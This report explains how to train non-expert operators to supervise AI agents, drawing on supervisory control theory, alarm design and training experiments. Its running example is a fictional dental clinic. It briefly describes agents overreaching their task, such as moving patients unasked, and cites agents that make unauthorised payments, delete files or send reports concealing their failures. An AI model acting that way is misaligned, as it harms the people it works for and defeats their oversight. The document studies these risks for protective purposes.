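# Training a non-expert to supervise an AI system safely: minimum competence, alarms and plain-language procedures

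## What a lay operator of an AI system does

An operator gives an automated system its task, watches it and can stop it. Airline pilots and control-room staff are operators, and they train for the role. AI systems now take instructions in ordinary language, so people with no such training have become operators too. A lay operator has no professional training in software, AI or the engineering of the system. For example, a shop owner who hands the shop's correspondence to an AI agent is a lay operator. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps using tools such as email, files, a browser or payments.

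A lay operator lacks expertise in AI but may be an expert in their own trade, as a doctor is in medicine. Not knowing the technology leads to different mistakes from not knowing the trade. A doctor who does not know the technology may not suspect that a fluent paragraph contains an invented fact, or that an agent can still open the mailbox after its task is over. Even someone who understands the software well cannot tell that a dose is wrong without knowing medicine.

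Trade knowledge therefore gives a lay operator something to check the system against, but the operator may not use it. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which physicians relied on a language model in their diagnoses even when the model was wrong. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper that draws on decades of automation research, also describe experts who rely too much on AI just outside their field, such as an experienced programmer working in an unfamiliar language.

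### Supervisory control

Engineers called this kind of work supervisory control long before AI agents existed. It means setting goals for an automated system, monitoring it and intervening, instead of doing the task by hand. In 1983 the US National Research Council invited nine specialists to discuss how to study it. Their report, *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), traces the term to an analogy with managing staff. A supervisor gives general directions, and the staff turn them into detailed actions and report back in summary. How closely the supervisor has to be involved depends on how capable the staff are. The report's simplest example is a lift operator who sees a passenger coming and presses the button that reopens the doors. Most of the others involve large machines such as aircraft, ships and power stations.

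The supervisor repeats five steps: planning, instructing the computer, monitoring, intervening, and learning from the experience. While monitoring, the supervisor constantly makes small adjustments. An intervention leads to new instructions after a somewhat longer interval, and lessons reach the next plan slowly. In the undated essay *Automation*, Sheridan adds a sixth step, diagnosing the problem, between monitoring and intervening.

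For a lay operator a slightly different division is more useful:

1. Set the goal and its limits.
2. Watch.
3. Notice a problem.
4. Decide what to do about it.
5. Stop or correct the system.
6. Recover and report.

This report treats planning and instructing as one task, because a lay operator does both by writing a message. It treats watching and noticing as separate tasks, because a person can look at a screen all morning and miss a fault on it. Recovery is also a separate task, because an agent's mistakes often go out as emails or payments before anyone sees them.

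### A constructed example: the dental clinic

In this fictional example, the office manager of a small dental clinic has run its front desk for eleven years and has no training in software. The clinic connects an AI agent to its mailbox, appointment book and dental supplier account, which has the clinic's payment card on file. The agent answers routine email, books and moves appointments, and reorders supplies while the manager deals with patients at the desk.

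Her first task is to write down what she wants the agent to do, which is to answer questions about opening hours, fill cancelled slots from the waiting list, and keep gloves and anaesthetic in stock. She adds that it must not give clinical advice by email, place an order above $400 without her approval, or change the appointment of anyone who has reported pain. She leaves out much that any receptionist would learn in the first month, such as that one family always comes in together.

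Omissions of this kind matter more than they did with older machines. Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, watched 19 experienced software developers supervise coding agents on their own projects for about 40 minutes each, then had them diagram how they worked. In the classical cycle, a supervisor plans and then translates the plan into commands. These developers mostly skipped the translation because the agent could act directly on a plan in plain language. One said that "the planning itself was the teaching". Another said that a plan never captures all of the intent, that the agent fills the gaps by guessing, and that the guesses become visible only when the agent returns its work.

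The manager's next task is to watch the system, which will happen briefly, between phone calls. Park and colleagues found similar habits among professional developers, and had to add a stage called "wait" to the classical cycle for the periods when developers left the agent running and did other work or watched videos. They also made review of the finished work a separate stage from monitoring. In an initial sample of 30 threads from developers' public discussions on the forum site Reddit, they found 366 passages about reviewing and 73 about monitoring. These counts are a poor measure of how developers spend their time, because they reflect what people wrote about, in threads the researchers chose for being rich in such passages. The counts do suggest that much supervision of agents happens after the agent has finished its work.

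Two kinds of trouble at the clinic will come without warning. Overreach is an action by an AI agent that goes beyond the task it was given. For example, the manager asks it to fill one cancelled slot, and it also moves three other patients to close the gaps in the afternoon. A silent defect is an error that sets off no alarm and passes the checks supplied with the system. For example, the agent books a root canal into a half-hour slot when the dentist needs ninety minutes, and the appointment book shows no clash. The manager would see the mistake at a glance if she looked, but a software engineer probably would not.

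Then she has to decide whether the oddity is harmless, worth one correction, or a reason to halt everything, which would let the email pile up. She needs to know whether the agent has done the same to other patients and whether it is still doing it, but not why it chose half an hour.

The manager can correct the agent by writing to it again or by doing the job herself. The developers in the study did both, and took over by hand when the change was small or when they expected further prompting to be inefficient. The manager cannot repair software, but she can take over by telephoning a patient and moving an appointment. To stop the agent, she needs to know in advance whether closing the window ends its work or only hides it.

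Her remaining task is recovery. She rings the patients, cancels the wrong order while the supplier still allows it, and tells the clinic's owner and the company that sells the agent what happened. She may also add a line to her instructions about the length of a root canal. The developers did much the same when they recorded lessons in files for the agent to use on later tasks. This corresponds to the step in Sheridan's cycle where the supervisor learns from the experience, except that part of the lesson is recorded in a document.

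### How an AI agent differs from earlier automation

An AI agent takes orders in ordinary language and chooses its own steps, whereas a thermostat or an autopilot accepts a small set of commands and follows rules its designers fixed. According to Mitchell and colleagues, developers build agents to work across many uses without step-by-step instructions, so nobody can list every sequence of actions, or every failure, in advance. Testing before release therefore covers less, and part of the checking falls to the user while the agent is running. The failures Mitchell and colleagues list include deleted files, unauthorised payments, private data made public, and reports from agents that conceal a failure. An operator who relies on the agent's own account of its work can therefore miss an important error.

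The difference is one of degree. Sheridan and Hennessy noted that nobody can plan control actions in detail for rare, unfamiliar situations. Such situations are the exception in a power station, but an agent that reads incoming email may meet one whenever a patient writes something unexpected.

It is an open question how far the older theory applies to AI agents. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes a case close to the clinic's, in which a "Secretary Agent" sorts a researcher's mail, drafts replies and schedules meetings, handling dozens of items an hour. Reviewing every action would save her little or no work, but checking only overall patterns from time to time would reveal harm too late. Baum and colleagues also question two assumptions behind the older theory. The first is that there is a clear ground truth, a fact against which to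 compare the machine's behaviour. Sheridan's framework was developed around physical systems that have one. An altimeter shows whether the autopilot is holding its height, but no instrument shows whether a reply to a nervous patient was tactful. The second assumption is that supervising a machine is like supervising staff. A manager can ask an employee whether they see why something matters and correct a misunderstanding by talking, but Baum and colleagues argue that a conversation with an AI agent is not guaranteed to change how it behaves next time.

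Baum and colleagues would shift much of the operator's effort to before the agent acts. The operator writes down rules, values and the conditions under which the agent must hand a matter back, and revises them after each round of work. Their argument is philosophical, and they did not test it on operators. Some of the developers on Reddit similarly list what the agent must not touch before they let it start, but they know from experience what agents tend to get wrong. A lay operator who has to foresee everything at the outset needs knowledge that few lay operators have, and nobody has it for failures that have not been listed. Baum and colleagues keep intervention during the work as a complement, and the clinic could hardly do without it.

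### Alarms, notifications, permission prompts and procedures

A system that runs mostly unwatched must alert its operator when something needs attention. Sheridan and Hennessy wanted such a system to give the supervisor all the information a decision requires and no more, in the most understandable form, and to suggest courses of action or set out their likely results. Few messages on an ordinary screen come close to meeting that standard. The process industries, such as oil refining and chemicals, have the most careful vocabulary for such messages, but it applies to AI agents only by analogy.

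An alarm is a signal that something is wrong and that the operator must act within a limited time. The industry standards define it in nearly the same way, according to *When is an alarm not an alarm*, a page by the safety consultancy exida. A message that needs no action is a notification. A permission prompt is an AI agent's request for the operator to approve an action before the agent takes it.

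| Kind of message | Example from the clinic | What the manager must do | Term in the industry standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | The supplier has charged the card twice; the second order ships at 4 pm | Act before 4 pm | Alarm |
| Permission prompt | The agent requests approval for a $620 order of anaesthetic | Approve or refuse | Prompt |
| Notification | The agent has sent fourteen appointment reminders | Nothing | Notice |

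The standards also define an alert, which signals an abnormal condition that needs assessment or action but does not qualify as an alarm. A steep rise in the price of gloves would warrant an alert. For years the main American standard defined alerts but gave no advice on handling them. *Guidelines for Non-alarm Notifications* (2023), from the International Society of Automation (ISA), now covers alerts, prompts and notices.

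The standards treat a prompt as part of normal operation, but that classification can mislead when the prompt comes from an AI agent. A request to reorder gloves may appear in the same grey box, with the same two buttons, as a request to email all 1,900 patients on file. Sending that email would be overreach, and the box may be the manager's only warning before it happens. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which people who face repeated requests stop paying close attention to what they approve.

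An alarm response procedure is a set of written steps for dealing with one particular alarm. It gives the alarm's likely cause, the action to take and what happens if the operator does nothing. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), states in *Why is alarm management an issue?* that every alarm should have a defined response and that operators should have enough time to carry it out before the situation gets worse. In IEC's international standard *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022), the alarm system is meant to support the operator's response as well as announce the fault. The standard divides the operator's part into detecting, diagnosing and responding, which correspond roughly to noticing, deciding, and stopping or correcting in the list of six tasks.

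### Automation bias and complacency

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system's output, or lack of output, instead of checking for oneself. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, an article on algorithmic advice in hiring, quotes a definition by Mosier and colleagues that distinguishes omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the system failed to detect it, from commission errors, in which a person follows a wrong recommendation. The manager makes an omission error if she assumes that the afternoon is in order because no alarm has sounded, and a commission error if she approves an order for forty boxes of anaesthetic because the agent proposed forty.

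Complacency is checking an automated system less than its real error rate warrants, usually after it has worked well for a while. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, which develops a questionnaire to measure the tendency, finds that most definitions also require the neglect to have led to a failure. Such definitions are poorly suited to prevention, because a manager who has stopped checking is exposed before anything goes wrong. Researchers have observed complacency in experts and novices alike, but a lay operator has particular difficulty judging how much checking is enough. That judgment requires some idea of the error rate, and the manager has only her impression of the past few weeks. Sheridan and Hennessy observed that operators act on how trustworthy a system seems to them, whatever its actual reliability. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge wrote in 1983 that automation also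 erodes the skills its operator needs for taking over.

### The questions and the evidence

Minimum competence is the least an operator must be able to recognise and do to use the system safely, given its other safeguards. For the office manager, a spending cap on the clinic's card removes some of the errors she would otherwise have to catch. Whoever gives her the job still has to work out what information an alarm must give for her to act on it correctly, how to write a procedure she can follow while a patient is waiting at the desk, and which training will help her notice a fault months after the course.

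Much of the relevant research predates AI agents and concerns control rooms, cars and defibrillators, so its findings may not apply to an agent that reads email. Theoretical conclusions are only as reliable as their assumptions about attention, skill and error rates. Experiments can show that a particular course or alarm text caused an improvement, but usually over a short period and with little at stake for the participants. Usage records show what people do with systems in service, though a logged approval does not show whether anyone read the request. Accident reports describe in detail how supervision failed on one occasion, but not how often the same arrangement worked. Official requirements show what regulators think an operator must be able to do, which is usually a judgement rather than a measurement of competence.

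## What theory says an operator must know and what an alarm is worth

### Three levels of behaviour

An operator following a familiar routine needs less knowledge than one facing a fault nobody has seen before. In *Skills, Rules, and Knowledge*, Rasmussen (1983) developed this distinction into a three-level scheme that became standard in research on control rooms.

- **Skill.** The person acts smoothly without conscious attention, as in riding a bicycle, and usually cannot explain how.
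- **Rule.** The person recognises a familiar situation and applies a stored rule, which may come from experience, a colleague or a written instruction.
- **Knowledge.** No rule fits, so the person has to work out a plan from an understanding of how the system works.

Rasmussen shows how an operator can need skill, rules and knowledge to use one flow meter. Holding the flow steady takes skill, and the operator follows the needle much as a driver follows a lane. If the meter still shows a flow when the valve is closed, the rule is to recalibrate the meter. If the reading persists after that, no rule applies, and the operator must use knowledge of the pipes, where there may be a leak.

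People find it hard to switch from following rules to reasoning from knowledge. Rasmussen illustrates this with testimony that operators gave to Congress after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station. One had interpreted a gauge according to the emergency procedure, which covered only the accidents the designers had anticipated. Nobody had written a procedure for the crew's situation, and another operator said they were still trying to determine which one to follow.

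The office manager at the dental clinic needs little at the skill level, because she does not steer the agent by hand. The danger at that level is approval fatigue, which can lead her to approve permission prompts without thinking. Most of what she can learn in a short course is at the rule level, for example that any email mentioning swelling goes to the dentist. Lecture notes by Chris Johnson list the typical errors at this level as misjudging the situation, applying the wrong rule and misremembering the right one. To work at the knowledge level, she would have to understand the agent well enough to explain why it has started sending reminders to the wrong patients after months of sending them correctly.

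Stanton, in *Alarm initiated activities*, reports the objection that the scheme oversimplifies how people think, and the reply that Rasmussen meant it as a framework, not a complete psychological theory. Stanton also cites studies in which reasoning from rules worked better for routine failures and reasoning from knowledge for new ones. This is awkward for a lay operator because the psychologist James Reason, whom Stanton quotes, thought most serious incidents start in a familiar way and then become new.

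### Deriving minimum competence

A lay operator does not have to handle every failure alone. Minimum competence follows from a subtraction:

*What the operator must handle = all harmful failures − those a safeguard covers − those an expert can deal with in time*

At the clinic, the spending cap blocks an order for forty boxes of anaesthetic. If a patient writes that her face has swollen since an extraction, the dentist in the next room can decide what to do. Neither a safeguard nor an outside expert will catch a root canal booked into a half-hour slot, so the manager must be able to spot and correct that mistake herself.

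Help from other people and built-in safeguards reduce what the operator must know, but never to zero. The dentist can help only if the manager notices the email and fetches him. A helpline that doesn't open until nine the next morning can't help when something goes wrong at four in the afternoon. The manager also has to know whether the spending cap is still on, since someone may have lifted it for a large order and forgotten to restore it.

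An operator can manage with much less knowledge if she stops the agent and calls for help whenever it does something she cannot explain. The clinic manager then only has to recognise when she doesn't understand what the agent is doing. This rule works where stopping is safe, as it is at the clinic, where the email can wait for an afternoon. Stopping a car in the fast lane of a motorway is dangerous, so the operator there needs driving skill, or the car needs a safe way to stop by itself.

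Interface design can also let the operator work at a lower level. Rasmussen and Vicente, in *On Applying the Skills, Rules, Knowledge Framework to Interface Design*, propose that a display should support all three levels without forcing the user to a higher one than the task demands. For example, the manager can apply a rule if the message reads "three patients moved without your approval", but she would have to work out what had happened if she saw a list of database changes instead.

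If something remains that the operator cannot learn to do, the clinic should add a safeguard, arrange for an expert or keep that task away from the agent. The derivation's weak point is its starting list of failures, which can never be complete for an AI agent. The stop rule has to cover the failures missing from that list, but it can do so only if the manager notices that something is wrong.

### Bainbridge's argument

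Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automation undermines both the operator's ability to notice a fault and the ability to take over afterwards. She wrote about the process industries, with some examples from aircraft. Her argument runs as follows:

1. Designers consider the operator unreliable and automate whatever they can. The operator keeps the tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate.
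2. Those tasks are to monitor the automation and, when it fails, to take over or call someone more experienced.
3. Taking over requires practised skill, which fades without use. The operator also takes over when something is already wrong, and that calls for more skill than usual.
4. It requires an up-to-date picture of the process as well. Operators who ran a plant by hand might arrive fifteen to thirty minutes early to form one. Someone who must act at once has to do without it.
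5. Even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching a display on which little happens for more than about half an hour. An alarm must therefore do the watching, and somebody then has to notice when the alarm fails.
6. A computer that decides faster than a person, and weighs more information, is beyond checking in real time. The operator can judge only whether its decisions look acceptable.

Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

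Operators can lose a skill through disuse only if they once had it. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day, which were run by former manual operators, were "riding on their skills", and that later generations of operators could not be expected to have those skills.

The office manager booked appointments by hand for eleven years, so in that part of the job she resembles Bainbridge's former manual operators and will slowly get out of practice. She never had any skill with software, but she doesn't need it to take over by telephone. Her eventual successor may start when the agent already does all the booking, and so will never have learned which patients always run late. Bainbridge's conclusion holds more strongly for the successor, even though no skill has faded. A refresher course can't restore what the successor never learned, and Bainbridge doubted that people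 understand or remember much of what they learn in a classroom without practice.

The limits on attention apply to both skilled and unskilled operators. The argument about checking is weaker at the clinic, because it depends on the computer deciding better than the person. The clinic bought its agent to save time, and the manager can judge a booking in a few seconds. But if the agent answers a patient in Polish, which nobody at the clinic reads, the argument fully applies.

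Bainbridge suggested that operators take manual control for a short period in every shift, or practise on a simulator where that isn't possible. The manager could do the bookings herself one morning a week, though this would use up some of the time the agent saves. Bainbridge also thought it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to supply intelligence when the instructions don't cover a situation. This is a fair objection to a course made up only of rules. It applies less to the stop rule, because the manager only has to recognise a gap in her instructions, not fill it. Bainbridge drew on studies of plant operators and pilots, but she did not test her argument as a whole.

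### Capability and feasibility

A well-trained operator may still be unable to prevent harm if intervention isn't feasible. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), which sets out a framework for human oversight of AI in high-risk uses, distinguishes the overseer's capability from the feasibility of the intervention.

Capability is whether the person can act. It includes authority, skill, willingness, a correct understanding of the situation, and coordination with anyone who shares the job. Feasibility is whether a suitable intervention exists at that moment, whether it would deal with the risk, and how much effort, money and disruption it would involve.

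Suppose the agent emails one patient's treatment record to another patient. The manager sees it within a minute, knows what it means and has the owner's permission to do whatever is necessary. If the mail system cannot recall a message, she can apologise and report the breach, but she cannot prevent it. More training would not have helped her, but a ten-minute delay on outgoing mail would have given her time to stop the message.

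Training therefore improves capability, but only parts of it. A course can teach the manager to recognise a misdirected record and use the stop button, but the clinic's owner has to give her permission to press it. The course may also make her more willing to press it, but that will not last if the owner complains whenever the email piles up. Training also affects feasibility slightly, because Gaube and colleagues count effort under feasibility and practice reduces effort, but practice cannot create a recall function or a delay.

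Monitoring has a similar limit. According to Gaube and colleagues, the overseer must have the relevant information, detect it and interpret it correctly. Training can improve detection and interpretation, but if the agent's log leaves out which patients it moved, even an expert cannot learn that from the log.

The researchers applied a template based on the framework to hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, it revealed a risk that two overseers would each leave responsibility to the other. This is some evidence that the template helps people find gaps in a plan, but the researchers did not measure whether overseers who used it caught more errors.

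### How many alarms are true

An alarm can spare the manager from watching the agent, but its usefulness depends on the share of alarms that are true, called the predictive value. This depends on three numbers: the proportion of actions that are harmful (*p*), the proportion of harmful actions that set off the alarm (*h*), and the proportion of harmless actions that set it off (*f*).

*Predictive value = (p × h) ÷ [(p × h) + ((1 − p) × f)]*

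Suppose that 1 of the agent's actions in 200 is harmful, and that the alarm catches 90% of those but also fires on 5% of the harmless ones. Then:

*(0.005 × 0.9) ÷ [(0.005 × 0.9) + (0.995 × 0.05)] = 0.0045 ÷ 0.05425 ≈ 8%*

At 100 actions a day, the agent takes 2,000 in four working weeks, of which 10 are harmful and 1,990 harmless. The alarm fires on 90% of the harmful actions, which is 9, and on 5% of the harmless ones, which is about 100. The manager gets five or six alarms a day, with about eleven false alarms for every true one. Most alarms are false because harmful actions are so rare. Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997), in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, describe the same problem in cars, where collisions are so rare that most warnings can be false even when the alarm is sensitive and has a low false alarm rate.

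The table shows what happens to the 2,000 actions when one thing changes at a time.

| Situation | Harmful actions caught | False alarms | True alarms as a share of all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original alarm | 9 of 10 | about 100 | 8% |
| Alarm catches every harmful action | 10 of 10 | about 100 | 9% |
| Alarm fires on only 0.5% of harmless actions | 9 of 10 | about 10 | 47% |
| Original alarm with a stricter threshold | about 6 of 10 | about 10 | 39% |
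| Original alarm, but only 1 action in 2,000 is harmful | 0.9 of 1, on average | about 100 | 0.9% |

Catching more harmful actions hardly changes the predictive value, whereas cutting false alarms to a tenth raises it to about 47%. That improvement requires a better detector, because if the supplier only makes the existing alarm less sensitive, it will also miss more harmful actions. The 6 in 10 in the table comes from the standard signal detection model, which assumes that warning scores for harmful and harmless actions form two overlapping bell curves of equal width.

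The last row shows that if the agent becomes ten times safer and the alarm stays the same, fewer than 1 alarm in 100 is true. Bainbridge would have recognised the irony that the clinic is better off, but the manager has much less reason to believe any particular alarm.

An alarm that is usually false may still be worth checking. If a check takes two minutes and the manager's time costs $30 an hour, each check costs $1. If 8% of alarms are true, checking them is worthwhile when a true alarm prevents more than about $12 of harm. Over the four weeks, the manager would spend about three and a half hours checking alarms, compared with 67 hours checking every action. An action that sets off no alarm has only about a 1 in 1,900 chance of being harmful, but one of the ten harmful actions still gets through.

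Training doesn't change any of these figures, but it can teach the manager to tell true alarms from false ones faster and more accurately if the message contains enough information. The calculation also requires a value for *p*, and few clinics will know how often their agent does harm. That rate may change when the supplier updates the agent or the clinic gives it a new task.

### The time budget

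A true alarm is useful only if the operator can act on it before the harm occurs:

*time to notice + time to read + time to decide + time to act < time before harm*

The table below uses invented figures, with all times in minutes. The manager is often with patients and takes four minutes on average to notice an alarm.

| Alarm | Time before harm | Needed without training (notice + read + decide + act) | Needed with training | Result |
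|---|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier has charged for an order twice and ships it at 4 pm | 150 | 4 + 2 + 15 + 10 = 31 | 4 + 1 + 3 + 3 = 11 | In time either way |
| The agent has moved three patients, whose text messages go out in ten minutes | 10 | 4 + 1 + 6 + 3 = 14 | 4 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 7 | In time only with training |
| The agent has begun emailing all 1,900 patients, ten a second | about 3 | 4 + 1 + 3 + 1 = 9 | 4 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 5.5 | Too late either way |

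The last message in the mass email goes out before the manager notices the alarm, so even an instant response would be too late. Training cannot make an alarm useful when the harm is complete before the operator notices the alarm or before the system can respond to a stop command. The clinic has to either hold large mailings for approval, which gives her more time, or have the system stop them automatically.

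Averages can be misleading here because if the manager spends twenty minutes helping an anxious patient, she misses the ten-minute deadline for the text messages, however good her training.

Bainbridge set a similar limit for industrial plants. Manual shutdown is possible if the process can be left for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening. A failure that develops within seconds needs a reliable automatic response, and if engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the process. For speeds in between, she thought frequent practice on a realistic simulator could give the operator some extra time.

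An alarm's designer can often shorten the operator's decision more than any other step. Stanton divides the handling of an alarm into observing, accepting, analysing, investigating, correcting and monitoring, and finds that operators skip the investigation in routine incidents. In one of his examples, an alarm signals that a pump has overheated. The cause may be a faulty pump, an empty storage vessel, a blocked or leaking pipe, or a closed valve, but the operator can save the pump by switching it off without knowing which. A lay operator likewise needs to be able to make the situation safe first and leave the diagnosis to someone else.

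Time runs out faster when several alarms go off at once. Stanton describes research by Moray and Rotenberg in which people did not act on a second fault until they had finished with the first. If the double charge and the moved appointments set off alarms together, and the manager starts with the charge, the eleven minutes she spends on it use up the ten she had for the text messages.

An earlier alarm would give her more time. Jones's thesis on collision warnings, *Approaches to Enhance Driver Situational Assessment Aids*, describes a trade-off for drivers. An early warning improves the chance of avoiding the hazard, but it is more likely to be unnecessary because the hazard may disappear by itself. Lengthening the time budget this way therefore tends to lower the alarm's predictive value.

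The calculations also assume that the manager opens every alarm, which theory cannot establish. At $1 a check, she has good reason to open them all, even when eleven in twelve are false. But after a few weeks of false alarms she may silence them unread, which *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* calls the cry-wolf effect. Experiments on false alarms and records of what operators approve at work are needed to find out how soon that happens and whether training delays it.

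## Experiments on training operators

Researchers can test advice on training by teaching two groups differently and comparing how well they work afterwards. They have mostly done this with older automation, such as a switch panel, a simulated factory, a word processor or a spacecraft's air supply. Many participants were students who had never seen the equipment, so they resemble a lay operator on the first day more than an experienced office manager.

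### How much of the workings to explain

In *The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device*, Kieras and Bovair (1983) tested whether people operate a device better when they understand how it works. The 40 students in the experiment used a panel with a power switch, a selector, two buttons and four lights, and their task was to make one of the lights flash. Each student learned ten procedures, two for a working panel and eight for a panel in which a hidden part had failed.

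Half the students learned the procedures by rote. The other half first learned how the device worked. They read that it fired a weapon on the starship Enterprise, studied a diagram of how energy flowed from part to part, and had to answer every quiz question correctly. Both groups then trained the same way, repeating each procedure until they got it right three times in a row.

| Measure | Rote group | Group with the explanation |
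|---|---|---|
| Average time to learn one procedure | 270 seconds | 194 seconds |
| Errors per procedure while learning | 0.93 | 0.44 |
| Correct responses over three tests | 67% | 80% |
| Correct responses after one week | 71% | 78% |
| Shortcuts taken after one week, where one existed | 16% | 48% |

Students took an average of 1,141 seconds to learn the explanation, and it saved them about 760 seconds of training, so they spent about six minutes longer overall. At that rate, an operator would have to learn about fifteen procedures before the explanation saved as much training time as it took. The better reason to give the explanation is its effect on what people can do after training.

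Understanding the device also led some students to give up without pressing the button, because they wrongly concluded that it could not work. This accounted for 28% of the errors in the group with the explanation and 5% in the rote group. Both groups did badly in one case where the lights showed that the backup energy source would not help. After a week, only 11% of the students with the explanation and 21% of the rote group handled it correctly. Most had reduced the fault procedures to the habit of trying one source and then the other.

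In a second experiment, ten students had to work out the procedures without instruction. On their first pass through the malfunctions, students who knew how the device worked tried about 9 actions per case, and the uninformed students tried about 23. By the last pass both groups needed about 8, so the uninformed students did eventually learn by trial and error. However, half of their button presses made no sense for the device, compared with one in nine for the informed students. Wrong presses did no harm on that panel, but trial and error might do harm with an agent that can email 1,900 patients.

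The explanation had combined a story, some background on the components and a map of the connections. Kieras (1984), in *A Simulation Model for Procedure Inference From a Mental Model*, tested these parts separately with 30 students in four groups. Students who learned which control lay on which energy path needed an average of 6.3 actions to work out a procedure, whether or not they also had the story. Students who read the story and its invented physics but learned nothing about the controls needed 17.7, and those who had no explanation needed 24.3. The story made no statistically significant difference, though the two groups without the map had only five students each. Kieras also excluded the data of nine other people, for reasons that included failure to understand the instructions, but a course for lay operators has to teach such people too.

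At the clinic, the useful knowledge would be a map of what the agent can reach and what each control cuts off. It would show that the agent can send email from this mailbox, change this appointment book and charge this card, and that the stop button ends the current task but does not recall reminders already in the queue. A lecture on how language models learn from text would correspond to the invented physics. The comparison is imperfect because the panel, unlike the agent, always responded to the same settings in the same way. The manager can use the map to work out what the agent is able to do and what removing the card would prevent, but not what the agent will do.

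In *The effects of type of knowledge upon human problem solving*, Morris and Rouse (1985) found no benefit from teaching operators the principles of how a plant behaves. Their participants ran a simulated production plant after receiving minimal instruction, either alone or with operating procedures, principles, or both. A written test showed that the groups had learned different things, but they produced equally well and were equally good at diagnosing unfamiliar faults. The groups taught procedures kept the plant steadier.

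This is compatible with the switch-panel results if operators benefit only from knowledge that leads to a particular action, which is how Kieras and Bovair explained their own findings. A person who knows that a selector connects the backup source knows what to turn, but one who knows how a plant's variables affect one another must still work out what to do while the plant is running. Interviews with Patriot missile crews suggest something similar. In Drzymala, Graves and colleagues (2019), *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems*, an incomplete understanding of the system ranked as the greatest threat to a mission, but this meant a poor grasp of the system's limits and of how the operator's own actions affect it.

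Procedures did not help people reason their way through unfamiliar faults either, which supports the rule of stopping and calling for help. In her dissertation on the same experiment, *Human Problem Solving in Process Control* (1983), Morris recommended putting effort into good procedures, using theory sparingly, and evaluating operators on the real or simulated process as well as in words. A manager who can define overreach in a quiz may still fail to notice in the appointment book that three patients' appointments have been moved.

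### Getting beginners started

First-time computer users often get lost before they reach anything difficult. John Carroll and his colleagues at IBM worked on this problem with word processors in the 1980s. Their minimal manual starts learners on real tasks, leaves out most explanation and helps them recognise and undo mistakes. Carroll, Smith-Kerker and colleagues (1987), in *The Minimal Manual*, reported that first-time users learned in 40% less time than with a conventional manual and retained the skills 58% better.

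*Designing Minimal Computer Manuals from Scratch* describes a test on email, which is closer to the clinic's work. Thirty novices used either a commercial manual or a minimal one with about 13% as many pages. Those with the minimal manual learned 30% faster, used the system more effectively and recovered better from mistakes. The designers had asked experts what a novice would need, then revised the text with novices' help until they reached a seventh version. A clinic that only cuts the supplier's manual to a tenth of its length would not get the same result. Williams and Farkas, in *Minimalism Reconsidered*, complain that practitioners often mistake the method for a rule to be brief.

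Even a short manual can explain too much. *What kind of minimal instruction manual is the most effective* (1987) compared four manuals for a word processor. One gave only the essential information, another added practice, a third added description and explanation, and the fourth left users to infer some of the essentials. People learned best from the fourth, particularly for realistic tasks. A trainer at the clinic could therefore ask the manager what will happen to a half-finished mailing if she presses stop, then let her find out on a practice system. The trainer would still have to check her answer, because she should not have to infer anything that could hurt a patient if she guessed wrong.

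Carroll also tried making some mistakes impossible. In *Blocking Learner Error States in a Training-Wheels System*, Carroll and Carrithers disabled functions of a commercial word processor that beginners do not usually need but often enter by accident. In two experiments, people learned more efficiently with the restricted version, whether they learned by doing or followed a book. The restrictions may have helped by saving time, since in an earlier experiment with a training-wheels interface, people on the full system spent almost a quarter of their time recovering from errors that the restricted system blocked.

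In *Prompting, feedback and error correction in the design of a scenario machine*, Carroll and Kay gave learners only one path through the software. These learners got started more easily than people who trained on the full commercial system. A version that prompted the learner and corrected errors automatically was particularly efficient.

Limiting an AI agent's permissions can serve as training wheels. For the first few weeks the agent might draft replies but not send them, and propose orders but not place them, so the manager could approve the wrong thing without consequences. But unlike a word processor, which only carries out commands, an AI agent can make mistakes of its own. Much of supervision is catching these mistakes, and a learner gets no practice at that if the training system never makes any.

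### Practice with a system that fails

In failure exposure, the trainer makes the automated system fail so that the trainee experiences its errors. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, compared this method with a simple warning. They recruited 24 engineering students and excluded one for not following the set procedure. The students supervised a spacecraft's simulated life-support system. An automated aid monitored the system for faults, raised an alarm, gave a diagnosis and listed the repair steps. The students could check everything the aid reported by calling up tank levels, flow rates and other readings.

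On the first day the students spent four hours learning to find and repair faults by hand. On the second they practised with the aid. The researchers told everyone that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. For half the students, the aid missed two of the ten practice faults, and the experimenter told them which faults they had detected. For the others it worked perfectly.

A 100-minute test with fourteen faults followed. The aid handled eleven correctly, missed two and misdiagnosed one.

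The first time the aid missed a fault, 80% of the students who had only been warned missed it too, compared with 18% (two people) of those who had practised with missed faults. The students who had practised also looked at more readings while no alarm was sounding, about 19 a minute compared with 14. But the practice did not improve how they handled wrong advice. Both groups checked about 60% of the readings they needed to confirm a diagnosis, and 74% of all the students carried out the wrong repair at the end.

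Students followed wrong advice partly because they checked too little. Those who caught the wrong diagnosis had checked 89% of the relevant readings on the earlier faults, compared with 49% for those who accepted it. But one in five of those who carried out the wrong repair had looked at every reading that contradicted it. Telling these students to check more would not help, because they need practice in recognising when a reading contradicts a diagnosis.

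Bahner and colleagues also summarise an earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hueper (2006), in which the aid gave false diagnoses during practice instead of missing faults. Those trainees later checked diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not look at more readings while the aid was silent. People seem to learn to distrust only the function that failed. Bahner and colleagues conclude that training should include failures of every main function of the system. For the clinic, that means including wrong bookings that trigger no alarm and wrong proposals for which the agent gives a plausible reason.

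### Teaching people about automation bias
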